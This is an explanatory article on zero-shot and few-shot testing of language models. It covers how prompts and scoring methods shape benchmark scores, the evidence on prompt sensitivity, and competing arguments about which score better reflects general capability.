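# Zero-shot and few-shot testing of language models: when out-of-the-box behaviour shows general capability

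## What zero-shot and few-shot tests are

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers on subjects such as school science, arithmetic or programming. The text given to the model for each question is called the prompt. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction or a question but no solved examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt includes a small number of solved examples of the same task before the question. Neither test changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training.

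Zero-shot and few-shot tests often give different scores for the same model on the same questions, and people disagree about which score better indicates general capability. The zero-shot score more closely reflects out-of-the-box behaviour, meaning what a released model does with a plain request, without examples, tuning or a search for better wording. Whether that makes it the better measure is harder to settle, partly because published scores differ in several ways besides the number of examples.

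### The parts of a prompt

A few-shot prompt has up to three parts: an instruction, the solved examples and the test question. Take the task of sorting messages to a shop. With no examples, the prompt might read:

```
Label each message as complaint, question or praise.

The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. →
```

With one example:

```
Label each message as complaint, question or praise.

Do you ship to Norway? → question
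The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. →
```

With five:

```
Label each message as complaint, question or praise.

Do you ship to Norway? → question
Best teapot I have ever owned. → praise
Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday. → complaint
Is the blue one back in stock? → question
Two of the six cups were missing. → complaint
The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. →
```

The right continuation is "complaint" each time. The instruction already names the task and the three labels, so a capable model could manage without the examples. The examples show that the answer is a single lower-case word and not, say, an apology to the customer. The line about Monday's parcel also shows that a message phrased as a question can count as a complaint, which the instruction leaves open.

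Researchers also call an example a "shot", a demonstration or an exemplar, so "5-shot" means five examples. Five is now a common number, partly because MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, came with a fixed set of five. However, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES* that one public leaderboard used 25 examples for a science test, 10 for a test of commonsense and 5 for another. Their proposed standard fixes five for every task, because more examples require more computation and seldom change scores much. They also picked the examples by hand, to avoid sets in which, for instance, four of the five answers are "A".

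### GPT-3 and the scale of task data

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot". OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in this paper. Brown, Mann and colleagues described four settings on a scale of how much task-specific data each one needs.

Fine-tuning, which uses the most data, changes the model's weights through further training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Few-shot testing doesn't change the weights. The model receives *K* examples, each a context with its completion, followed by one more context to complete. Brown and colleagues usually set *K* between 10 and 100, as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would hold, so their "few" was often well above the five typical today. One-shot testing provides a single example and a description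 of the task in ordinary language. Brown and colleagues treated it separately because it resembles how people often receive a task, for instance on a crowd-work site where the employer writes instructions and adds one worked example. Zero-shot testing provides only the description.

Brown and colleagues treated the settings as different trade-offs between benchmark scores and the amount of task data, rather than as rivals. They valued zero-shot testing for its convenience and possible robustness, but granted that it is sometimes "unfairly hard".

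Earlier writers had used "zero-shot transfer" for any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even when the prompt contained demonstrations, and some of the resulting confusion still lingers. In a footnote to the same paper, Brown and colleagues point out that such a model is "not truly learning from zero examples". They therefore use "in-context learning" for whatever a model does with the material in its prompt, and "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" for the number of demonstrations there. They leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. "Zero" refers only to the prompt, so a model trained on ten thousand examples of a task still takes a zero-shot test if the prompt contains none.

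Brown and colleagues then ran GPT-3 through the zero-, one- and few-shot settings on dozens of benchmarks. A few of the results:

| Benchmark | Zero examples | One example | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, % correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions, % correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
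| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending, % correct) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage, % correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are steady and modest. TriviaQA's two lower scores come from a development set and the 71.2 from its official test server, so the 71.2 is not quite comparable with them. Examples made almost no difference on HellaSwag but nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggested that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of answer they call for, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

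LAMBADA shows most clearly how examples can help. The correct answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a model that simply predicts text cannot tell that the sentence should end there, so it gives some probability to words that would continue it. Several fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt make it clear that the answer is exactly one word. The model did worse with one example in that format than with none, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the pattern.

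The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million weights up to GPT-3, and across 42 benchmarks the average zero-shot score rose steadily with size while the few-shot score rose faster. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank examples cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. Brown and colleagues wrote that the general pattern perhaps suggests larger models are better at learning from context, but they warned against treating the 42-benchmark average as a rigorous measure. GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, so its scores don't show how much examples affect the models of 2026.

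### Two ways of scoring an answer

The same prompt can yield different scores depending on how the tester reads off the answer. One method never lets the model write anything. For a multiple-choice question, the tester computes how probable the model makes each of the options as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. If *x* is the prompt, with any examples included, and *a* is an option made up of *m* tokens, then

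$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens of the option before it. These logarithms are never positive, so extra tokens tend to lower the sum, which gives short options an advantage. Suppose a one-token option scores −2.0 and a four-token option scores −4.8. The short option has the higher sum, but dividing by length gives −2.0 and −1.2 per token, so the long option then scores higher.

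Length normalisation divides an option's log-probability by its number of tokens or by its number of characters. The character count does not depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the same option would have after "Answer:" with no question before it, which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely in any context. No single correction is best on every test. When Gu and colleagues compared them on 15 models, dividing by characters gave the best result for every model on HellaSwag, and the "Answer:" correction did so for every model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

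Testers also choose how to present the question. Gu and colleagues give the example of a school science question about the main material of the Earth's core. A tester can list basalt, iron, magma and quartz under the letters A to D and compare the probabilities of the four letters. In the "cloze" format, the tester leaves out the list and compares the probabilities of the four words themselves. The choice of format can change scores greatly. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports zero-shot scores in both formats on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% in the cloze format and 25.9% with letters, which is about what a model would get by guessing. Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% in the cloze format.

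Published few-shot scores have the same problem. Gu and colleagues collected two ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B from different sources, 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% with letters. Both used 25 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the 18-point difference. For comparison, Llama 2 13B's published scores in the cloze format were 49.4% with no examples and 59.4% with 25. Comparing a zero-shot score from one report with a few-shot score from another may well measure the effect of the format.

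In the other scoring method, the model writes its answer and the tester extracts the part to be scored, usually with a rule such as "take the letter after the words 'the answer is'". The tester then compares it with the correct answer, looking for an exact match or measuring how many words overlap. The rule can fail to extract the answer correctly, but the method suits questions that have no list of options. It is often the only method available because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many companies sell access to a model without revealing its probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, therefore ranks options by log-probability for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed ones.

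### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much a prompt needs to contain depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, gives the standard example. Given a quiz question, a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data are usually followed by more quiz questions. The model may be able to produce the right answer, but the prompt doesn't indicate that an answer should come next.

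An instruction-tuned model is a text predictor that has been trained further to answer requests. Developers typically train it first on requests paired with good responses, then use preference tuning, which trains it on pairs of answers marked with the one people preferred. A reasoning model has also learned to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of a solution, before its final answer. Much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

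Olmo 3, a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, has base, Instruct and Think versions, which its developers test differently. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they test the base version on most benchmarks with three to eight examples: five for multiple-choice questions, eight for grade-school arithmetic and three for most Python programming tasks. For the Instruct and Think versions, they score only generated text because they consider this closer to real use. Their multiple-choice prompt for these versions replaces the examples with an instruction to summarise the reasoning and finish with a set phrase naming a letter.

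Some recent measurements support including examples when testing base models. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 small base models in four languages at successive points in their training. They looked for test set-ups that give developers a useful signal, meaning scores that rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. When set-ups differed only in the number of examples, five examples gave a more useful signal than none in 70% of comparisons. Five was also better for three larger models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Their explanation is that a base model may fail to infer the task from a short prompt. However, the result is about how steady the measurements are, and they add that a set-up can meet all three criteria while measuring something narrow.

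### Reasoning without examples

A zero-shot prompt can describe the task but lack a cue to reason step by step. Researchers first found that models do much better on arithmetic and logic problems when the examples in the prompt include worked steps as well as answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed that much of the gain is possible without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. Then they gave the model the question and its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as the answer.

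The table gives the percentage of correct answers from one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models of the time on MultiArith and GSM8K, two sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

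Eight solved problems in the prompt make the task and the form of the answer about as clear as they can be, but the model still got most of the questions wrong. It did far better when the prompt instead included a phrase that carries no information about the task. This suggests that the model failed these problems in the plain zero-shot test mostly because it needed room to write out its working, not because it misunderstood the task. The phrase did not help where working is of little use. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

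The step-by-step prompt is zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' definitions, because it contains no examples. It is less clearly "out of the box", because Kojima and colleagues chose its wording and tried alternatives. Reasoning models have largely removed this difficulty, since they write a chain of thought in response to a plain request, with no special wording.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance. Competence usually means the knowledge inside a system, and performance means the behaviour that shows it. Applied to a language model, this distinction seems to assume that the model has knowledge in the way a person does. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without that assumption. Performance is "how closely a system's behavior aligns with some normative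 standard of success", where the standard is specific to a task. Competence is the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions".

Performance and competence can occur without each other. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to suspect that a language model with a good score lacks competence, but slow to suspect that one with a bad score has it. The two use the term "auxiliary factors" for whatever impairs performance without being part of the ability under test.

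A test can make demands beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to English grammar. One method was to show a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better. The other was to check which sentence the model made more probable, without asking it anything. The second method often gave better results. To answer the question, a model has to judge the grammar and report its judgement in the right form, and a model could track grammar well without being good at that. The two methods can therefore support different conclusions about the same ability.

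Another kind is a limit on computation. A model that must answer immediately can fail a problem that it solves when allowed to write intermediate steps first, as in the arithmetic results above. Millière and Rathkopf make the same point about reasoning models, whose scores on difficult mathematics and science rise when testers let them use more tokens for reasoning. A failure when the model is allowed few tokens is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

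The definition of competence does not specify the ideal conditions. Zero-shot and few-shot testers disagree about what those conditions are, and therefore about which score is the right evidence of a model's general capability when its performance changes with the prompt. Suppose a model fails a set of problems after a bare request but solves them after five examples. Both scores correctly measure its performance. Someone who favours zero-shot testing will take the failure seriously, because the model did not solve the problems unaided and the examples may have supplied part of the solution. Someone who favours few-shot testing will suspect that the model failed because the bare request left the task unclear. A tester who wants to know the most the model can do will treat both scores as lower limits and try a better prompt, more computation, tools or further training.

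## The case for testing without examples

Developers now usually test instruction-tuned models without examples. Four arguments support this practice: zero-shot tests resemble the way people use models, working out what a request means is part of general competence, examples can mislead a model, and omitting examples leaves testers fewer choices to make. The argument about competence is the strongest, while recent measurements only partly support the claim that testers have fewer choices.

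### From few-shot to zero-shot reporting

Few-shot testing began as a necessity, because base models perform poorly when given a question without examples. Instruction tuning made it possible to ask questions directly, but testers took time to drop the examples, as Lambert recalls in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on post-training. Lambert's team still used a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot prompts when it trained Tülu 3, an open instruction-tuned model, in the summer of 2024.

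Testing practice had become mixed by December 2023, when Google published *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models. One row of its results table compares nine models on GSM8K. Gemini Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 answers. GPT-4's score came after fine-tuning, with five worked examples in the prompt. The prompt for Grok 1 had eight examples, and the one for Claude 2 had none.

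In 2024 OpenAI released *simple-evals*, a small library of tests, so that others could see how it obtained its published scores. In the documentation, OpenAI calls few-shot prompts "carryovers" from the testing of base models and of models that were worse at following instructions. OpenAI preferred zero-shot chain of thought, with simple instructions such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", because it considered this closer to realistic use. It still used three examples for DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the library in July 2025.

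Lambert writes that everyone was using zero-shot prompts by early 2025, and that few-shot prompts are now very rare for models with post-training. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests to rank models, listed "Zero-Shot Instruction Prompted" as one of four principles in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* in November 2026. The other three were standardised conditions, unbiased scoring and transparency. It says that clear instructions without demonstrations suit modern instruction-tuned and chat models.

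### Testing a model the way people use it

OpenAI prefers zero-shot prompts because people who use a chat model type a request without attaching solved examples. This reasoning assumes that a benchmark score is useful if it predicts how well a model will serve its users, and that it predicts this better when the test resembles their use.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, dispute the claim about users. They agree that tests should match use, but they defend few-shot benchmarks because they think real users do provide a few examples to show the kind of answer they want. A company that builds a product on a model can also write a set of examples once and send it with every customer's message. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that different users need different measures. Someone fitting a model to one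 task might compare models by each one's best score with any instruction, while a model's developer might care more about steady performance across many wordings. Records of real prompts can show how common each kind of use is. Even if many companies write examples, a zero-shot test is still the natural choice for predicting what an ordinary person gets from a chat window.

A more awkward problem is that a zero-shot prompt can be very different from a plain request. Among its office-work tests, Artificial Analysis gives the most weight to AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects in which a model works with files for up to 500 steps. The test is zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved project, but the prompt includes several hundred words on which folders the model may write to, which software is installed, how to recognise a network failure and how to submit the finished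 work. Tülu 3's zero-shot prompt for MMLU is shorter but includes two instructions to end with a set phrase naming a letter, which few users would write.

Supporters can reply that these instructions describe the working conditions and the form of the answer without showing how to solve anything. The instructions do depart from ordinary use, but that is no reason to depart further by adding examples. This is a fair defence of leaving examples out, but it means that "zero-shot" is not the same as "out of the box", since a zero-shot score can still depend on a prompt that an expert spent days refining.

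### Working out the task as part of the ability

A generally capable system should cope with tasks it hasn't been prepared for, and the first step in any such task is to understand what the user wants. Examples do part of this step for the model. The five examples in the prompt about messages to a shop show what form the answer should take, and they would reveal the three possible labels even if the instruction didn't list them. They also give a rough idea of how often each label occurs.

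Examples can raise a model's score simply by showing which label is most common. Suppose 80% of the messages in a test are questions. A model that always answers "question" would score 80% without reading any of them, and examples drawn from the same messages would point it towards that answer. An instruction that only lists the labels would not, so a high score is better evidence of general competence when the model reached it without examples.

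The obvious objection to testing without examples is that some requests do not contain enough information to identify the task. Brown and colleagues give the example of asking someone to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash". A competent person could produce several different tables, and a tester who had one layout in mind would mark most of them wrong. A model's failure would then show only that the request was vague. A tester can often solve this by naming the columns or listing the permitted labels in the instruction, which tells the model what form the answer should take without giving it solved cases to imitate. This works less well when the task depends on a standard that is hard to put into words, such as a particular magazine's sense of humour.

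Research on emergent abilities, usually defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, raised a related doubt about few-shot scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) discusses experiments from 2023 in which Sheng Lu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the exceptions relied on memorised facts about Hinduism and the other on the grammar of nonsense words. Sheng Lu's group concluded that the models' apparent reasoning abilities depended on in-context learning.

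On this view, a model shown five solved logic puzzles may find a pattern in them that happens to work. Its score would then reflect a general ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, not an ability to reason. If the model solves the puzzles with no examples, the tester can rule out that explanation, although the model may have practised on similar puzzles during training.

Failure without examples does not show that a model lacks an ability, since the model may only have misunderstood the request. In-context learning is also worth measuring in some tests, because picking up a new pattern from five cases is itself a general ability, and arguably a more useful one than solving logic puzzles. It is reasonable to ask testers to describe a few-shot success as a success with examples, not as proof of the ability named in the benchmark's title.

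The 2023 result is out of date. Berti and colleagues question its relevance in light of later models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The scores in *simple-evals* are more direct evidence, because OpenAI obtained most of them without examples. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 98.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Models of this kind don't need examples in the prompt to reason. The doubt about few-shot scores now applies only to tasks where a model still fails without examples.

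### Misleading patterns in the examples

Brown and colleagues mention avoiding spurious correlations, patterns that predict the answers in a particular set of data but have nothing to do with the task, as an advantage of zero-shot testing. Their main concern was fine-tuning, where a model can learn the quirks of one narrow source from thousands of examples, and they thought few-shot prompts reduced the danger. But even four examples contain accidental patterns. One label may be more common than another, and one example has to come last. If a model responds to such patterns, they affect its score.

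GPT-3's answers were affected by patterns in the order and labels of its examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version with 2.7 billion weights four extracts from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and asked it to label others. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. Such patterns can make a model look worse than it is. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the label it had just seen.

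However, leaving out the examples does not remove every misleading pattern. Even without examples, GPT-3 was more likely to choose topics whose names are common words. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of each. Brown and colleagues had allowed for this by making an exception for correlations that are widespread in a model's training text.

A tester can also correct for some of the bias that examples introduce. Zhao and colleagues replaced the test review with the meaningless text "N/A" and measured how probable the model made each label. Without a bias, both labels would get 50%. With one positive and one negative example in the prompt, the model gave "positive" 61.8%. Their correction chooses the label *y* with the highest value of

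$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{review})}{P(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{“N/A”})}$$

Suppose the model gives a real review a 58% chance of being positive and a 42% chance of being negative. The ratios are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is "negative". This procedure raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

A supporter of zero-shot testing can accept all this and still distinguish between the two biases. GPT-3's preference for common words was a property of the model, so its users met it too. The preference for "negative" after a negative example came from the tester's prompt, and someone who typed a plain request would never have encountered it. This argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much a given model still copies from its examples, and these measurements come from models of 2020.

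### Fewer choices for the tester

Anyone who tests a model has to word the instruction, lay out the question and decide how to score the answer. A few-shot tester must also choose the examples, their number, their order and the character that separates them. There are *k*! ways to order *k* examples, so four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. If scores depend on such details, a tester can try several prompts and find one that raises the score, or settle on a poor one by accident, and readers of the published score usually can't tell whether either happened.

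Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU shows how much can depend on the procedure. *Gemini* gives these scores:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% |

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, and the 32 is the number of answers Google sampled from the model, not the number of examples. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google took the most common one. Otherwise it took the single answer the model gave without a chain of thought. Google set the agreement threshold using a separate set of questions.

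GPT-4 was ahead by 2.7 points with five examples, and Gemini Ultra was ahead by about the same margin with CoT@32. But in the text of its report, Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's score with five examples. This used the better procedure for Gemini and the worse one for GPT-4, which widened Gemini's lead to 3.6 points. The table in *simple-evals* has a mismatch in the other direction. It lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 83.7% on MMLU, the same as Google's five-example score, and marks the prompt as "unknown". The same column gives zero-shot scores for OpenAI's own models.

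A rule against examples would have prevented only part of this. A tester can sample 32 answers and take a vote with no examples in the prompt, so two zero-shot scores can also come from very different procedures. A comparison is fair only if the whole procedure matches.

#### Early measurements of prompt sensitivity

The best-known evidence against few-shot prompts concerns the order of the examples. Zhao and colleagues found that rearranging the same four film reviews could move the smaller GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on models of several sizes. They saw similar swings and found no order that worked well for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with a version about half that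 size. The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on another classification task the standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

Changes in wording and layout also caused large swings in scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as capital letters, colons and spacing across 53 tasks. The typical gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. All these prompts contained one or five examples, so the study shows that scores can still depend on layout when examples are included, but it does not measure how sensitive zero-shot tests are.

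Mizrahi and colleagues provide better evidence about zero-shot prompts. They rewrote the instructions for each of 25 tasks in well over a hundred ways. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's scores by 28% on average and raised those of a larger model in the same family by 46%. They also measured how similar the model rankings were under different wordings, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for ten simple language tasks without examples, and from 0.63 to 0.87 for 15 harder tasks where the prompt included an example of the answer format. The tasks and models also differed between the two groups, so the example may not explain the difference, but these figures don't support the idea that zero-shot rankings are steadier.

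#### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ten sets of examples for each task, with each set arranged in ten orders. Averaged over the models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the choice of examples changed. Su and colleagues kept the examples fixed and tried 30 characters as the separator between them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed zero-shot prompts without altering their meaning and measured the drop in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows results for commercial models.

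| Source | What changed | Prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Order of examples | Few-shot | GPT-5-nano: standard deviation of 2.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Choice of examples | Few-shot | GPT-5-nano: standard deviation of 2.0 points |
| Su and colleagues | Character between examples | Few-shot | GPT-4o: from 33.0% to 78.6% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Rewording | Zero-shot | Largest drop: 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5 |
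| Romanou and colleagues | Extra spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | Zero-shot | Largest drop: 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 for GPT-5 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typing errors and other changes to words | Zero-shot | Largest drop: 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 |

These effects are not all on the same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.3 points implies a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is similar to the largest drop from rewording for GPT-5, which Romanou's team ran with minimal reasoning. The typing errors matter to users but have little bearing on the tester's freedom, because testers don't publish benchmark scores from prompts full of mistakes.

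A zero-shot prompt has no separator to get wrong, so it avoids the problem behind GPT-4o's 46-point range. That range makes a weaker case for dropping examples than its size suggests, because the worst score came from separating the examples with a question mark, which few testers would do. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, and Su and colleagues found that an ordinary line break works well with the open models they studied. A careful tester can avoid most of the damage, so the result is more worrying for someone who copies an unfamiliar template without checking it.

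Removing examples from the prompt may make a ranking of models less reliable. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models before and after each change to the prompt and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Under the most disruptive changes, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.67 without examples and 0.73 with them. Under the mildest, it was 0.87 to 0.91 without examples and 0.95 to 0.96 with them. Few-shot scores were not always steadier, however. In one case, extra characters around a few-shot prompt cut accuracy by as much as 27%.

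Much of the sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules or the probabilities of the options, and the second had another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of the open model Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the first method and 0.5 with the second. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human markers largely agreed with the judging model.

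This result also supports zero-shot testing. One of the main uses of examples is to get a model to answer in a form that a rigid scoring rule can process, and this is unnecessary when the scorer can interpret what an answer means. The wording of the instruction can still matter, especially for smaller models, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing with many wordings and reporting a summary suited to the purpose, such as the average or the best result. This is easier without examples, because the tester doesn't also have to vary which examples are used and in what order.

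## The case for testing with examples

A model that fails a zero-shot test may be unable to do the task, or it may have failed to identify the task the tester intended, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The main argument for including solved examples is that they make the second explanation less likely. Some researchers also argue that learning a new task from a few examples is the ability most worth measuring. The two arguments are in some tension, because the first assumes that the model could already do the task and the examples only identify it, while the second assumes that the model learns something from them.

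### Failing a task and misreading it

Brown and colleagues used a request for a table of 200-metre world records to show why a zero-shot test can be "unfairly hard". Even after careful clarification, it may be unclear whether the table should give only the current records or every record since 1900, whether men and women share a table, and whether indoor races count. A tester could settle all three questions, and any others they hadn't thought of, by providing one finished table for the 100 metres. Psychologists give people practice trials for much the same reason.

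Examples can help a model even when their labels are random. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, 16 randomly labelled sentences before each test question. Average accuracy on three sets of film reviews was 51.3% without examples, 67.7% with the randomly labelled ones and 72.6% with 16 correctly labelled ones. Random labels can't teach a model which reviews are positive, so GPT-J must already have had most of that ability. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ordinary zero-shot scores greatly underestimate what models can do. They tested early base models, for which a question without examples was especially unclear.

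### A Bayesian account of in-context learning

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned the task-specification argument into a probability model. One of its prompts gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein (German) and Mahatma Gandhi (Indian), then ends with "Marie Curie was". On its own, that phrase could continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". After the two examples, GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

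In this account, a model learns during training that documents follow many different patterns, and it uses the prompt to infer which pattern applies. If *t* stands for a possible task, then

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, t)\; p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the probability that the model gives this answer if it is doing task *t*. The second is the probability it assigns to that task after reading the whole prompt. Xie and colleagues use an integral over a continuous range of tasks, but a sum over a list works the same way. This simple version assumes that the examples affect the answer only by showing which task is wanted.

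Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it identifies the right task and 10% of the time otherwise. If it identifies the right task 40% of the time from an instruction alone, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. If examples raise that 40% to 95%, its accuracy becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Its accuracy when it identifies the right task is 90% in both tests, so a tester who took 42% as the measure of its ability would underestimate it by more than half.

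A few examples can be enough for such a change. Suppose each example is three times as likely to appear if the right task is the wanted one as it is under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each example then triples the odds on the right task. The odds start at 2 to 3, and three examples take them to 18 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95. In general, the evidence for a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks in proportion to

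$$e^{\,n r}$$

where *n* is the number of examples and *r* is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per example. Here *r* is −ln 3, or about −1.1. As long as *r* is negative, the wrong task's share approaches zero as the tester adds examples.

#### The assumptions behind the proof

Few-shot prompts differ from ordinary text, which complicates the mathematics. Biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but the prompt above jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A model trained on biographies would assign that jump a very low probability. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model's predictions still become as accurate as possible, provided that each example contains more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more of that information.

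The proof makes strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move through unseen states and produce a token at each one. The language model must have learned that text's probabilities exactly, and the task in the prompt must be one of those used to generate the training text. Human writing doesn't come from a process this simple, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to GPT-3 or its successors.

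Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text that met the first assumption and followed five patterns. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts followed patterns absent from the training text. In one set-up, a few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level before further examples raised it again. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unusual structure of the prompt caused the initial drop. GPT-3 showed a similar dip on LAMBADA.

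Later research has disputed how closely real models follow this account. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study in which language models broke a rule that a Bayesian learner must obey when the order of the data carries no information. Reordering the examples can also change a model's answer, which would not happen with a learner of this kind. The failure on unfamiliar patterns may not be general. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, includes research in which models behaved like a Bayesian predictor even on types of function absent from their training. The formula is probably best treated as a simplified description of what examples can do, not of the computation inside a model.

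#### What a rise in score can show

The Bayesian account predicts a higher score with examples, but so do other explanations. Suppose the invented model had recognised the task with a probability of 0.95 from the start, and the examples had taught it how to do the task, raising its accuracy once it recognised the task from 0.44 to 0.9. It would again score 42% without examples and 86% with them. The scores alone can't show whether the examples helped the model recognise the task or taught it how to do it. To find out, researchers have to alter the examples and see which changes affect the answers, as Lyu and colleagues did with random labels.

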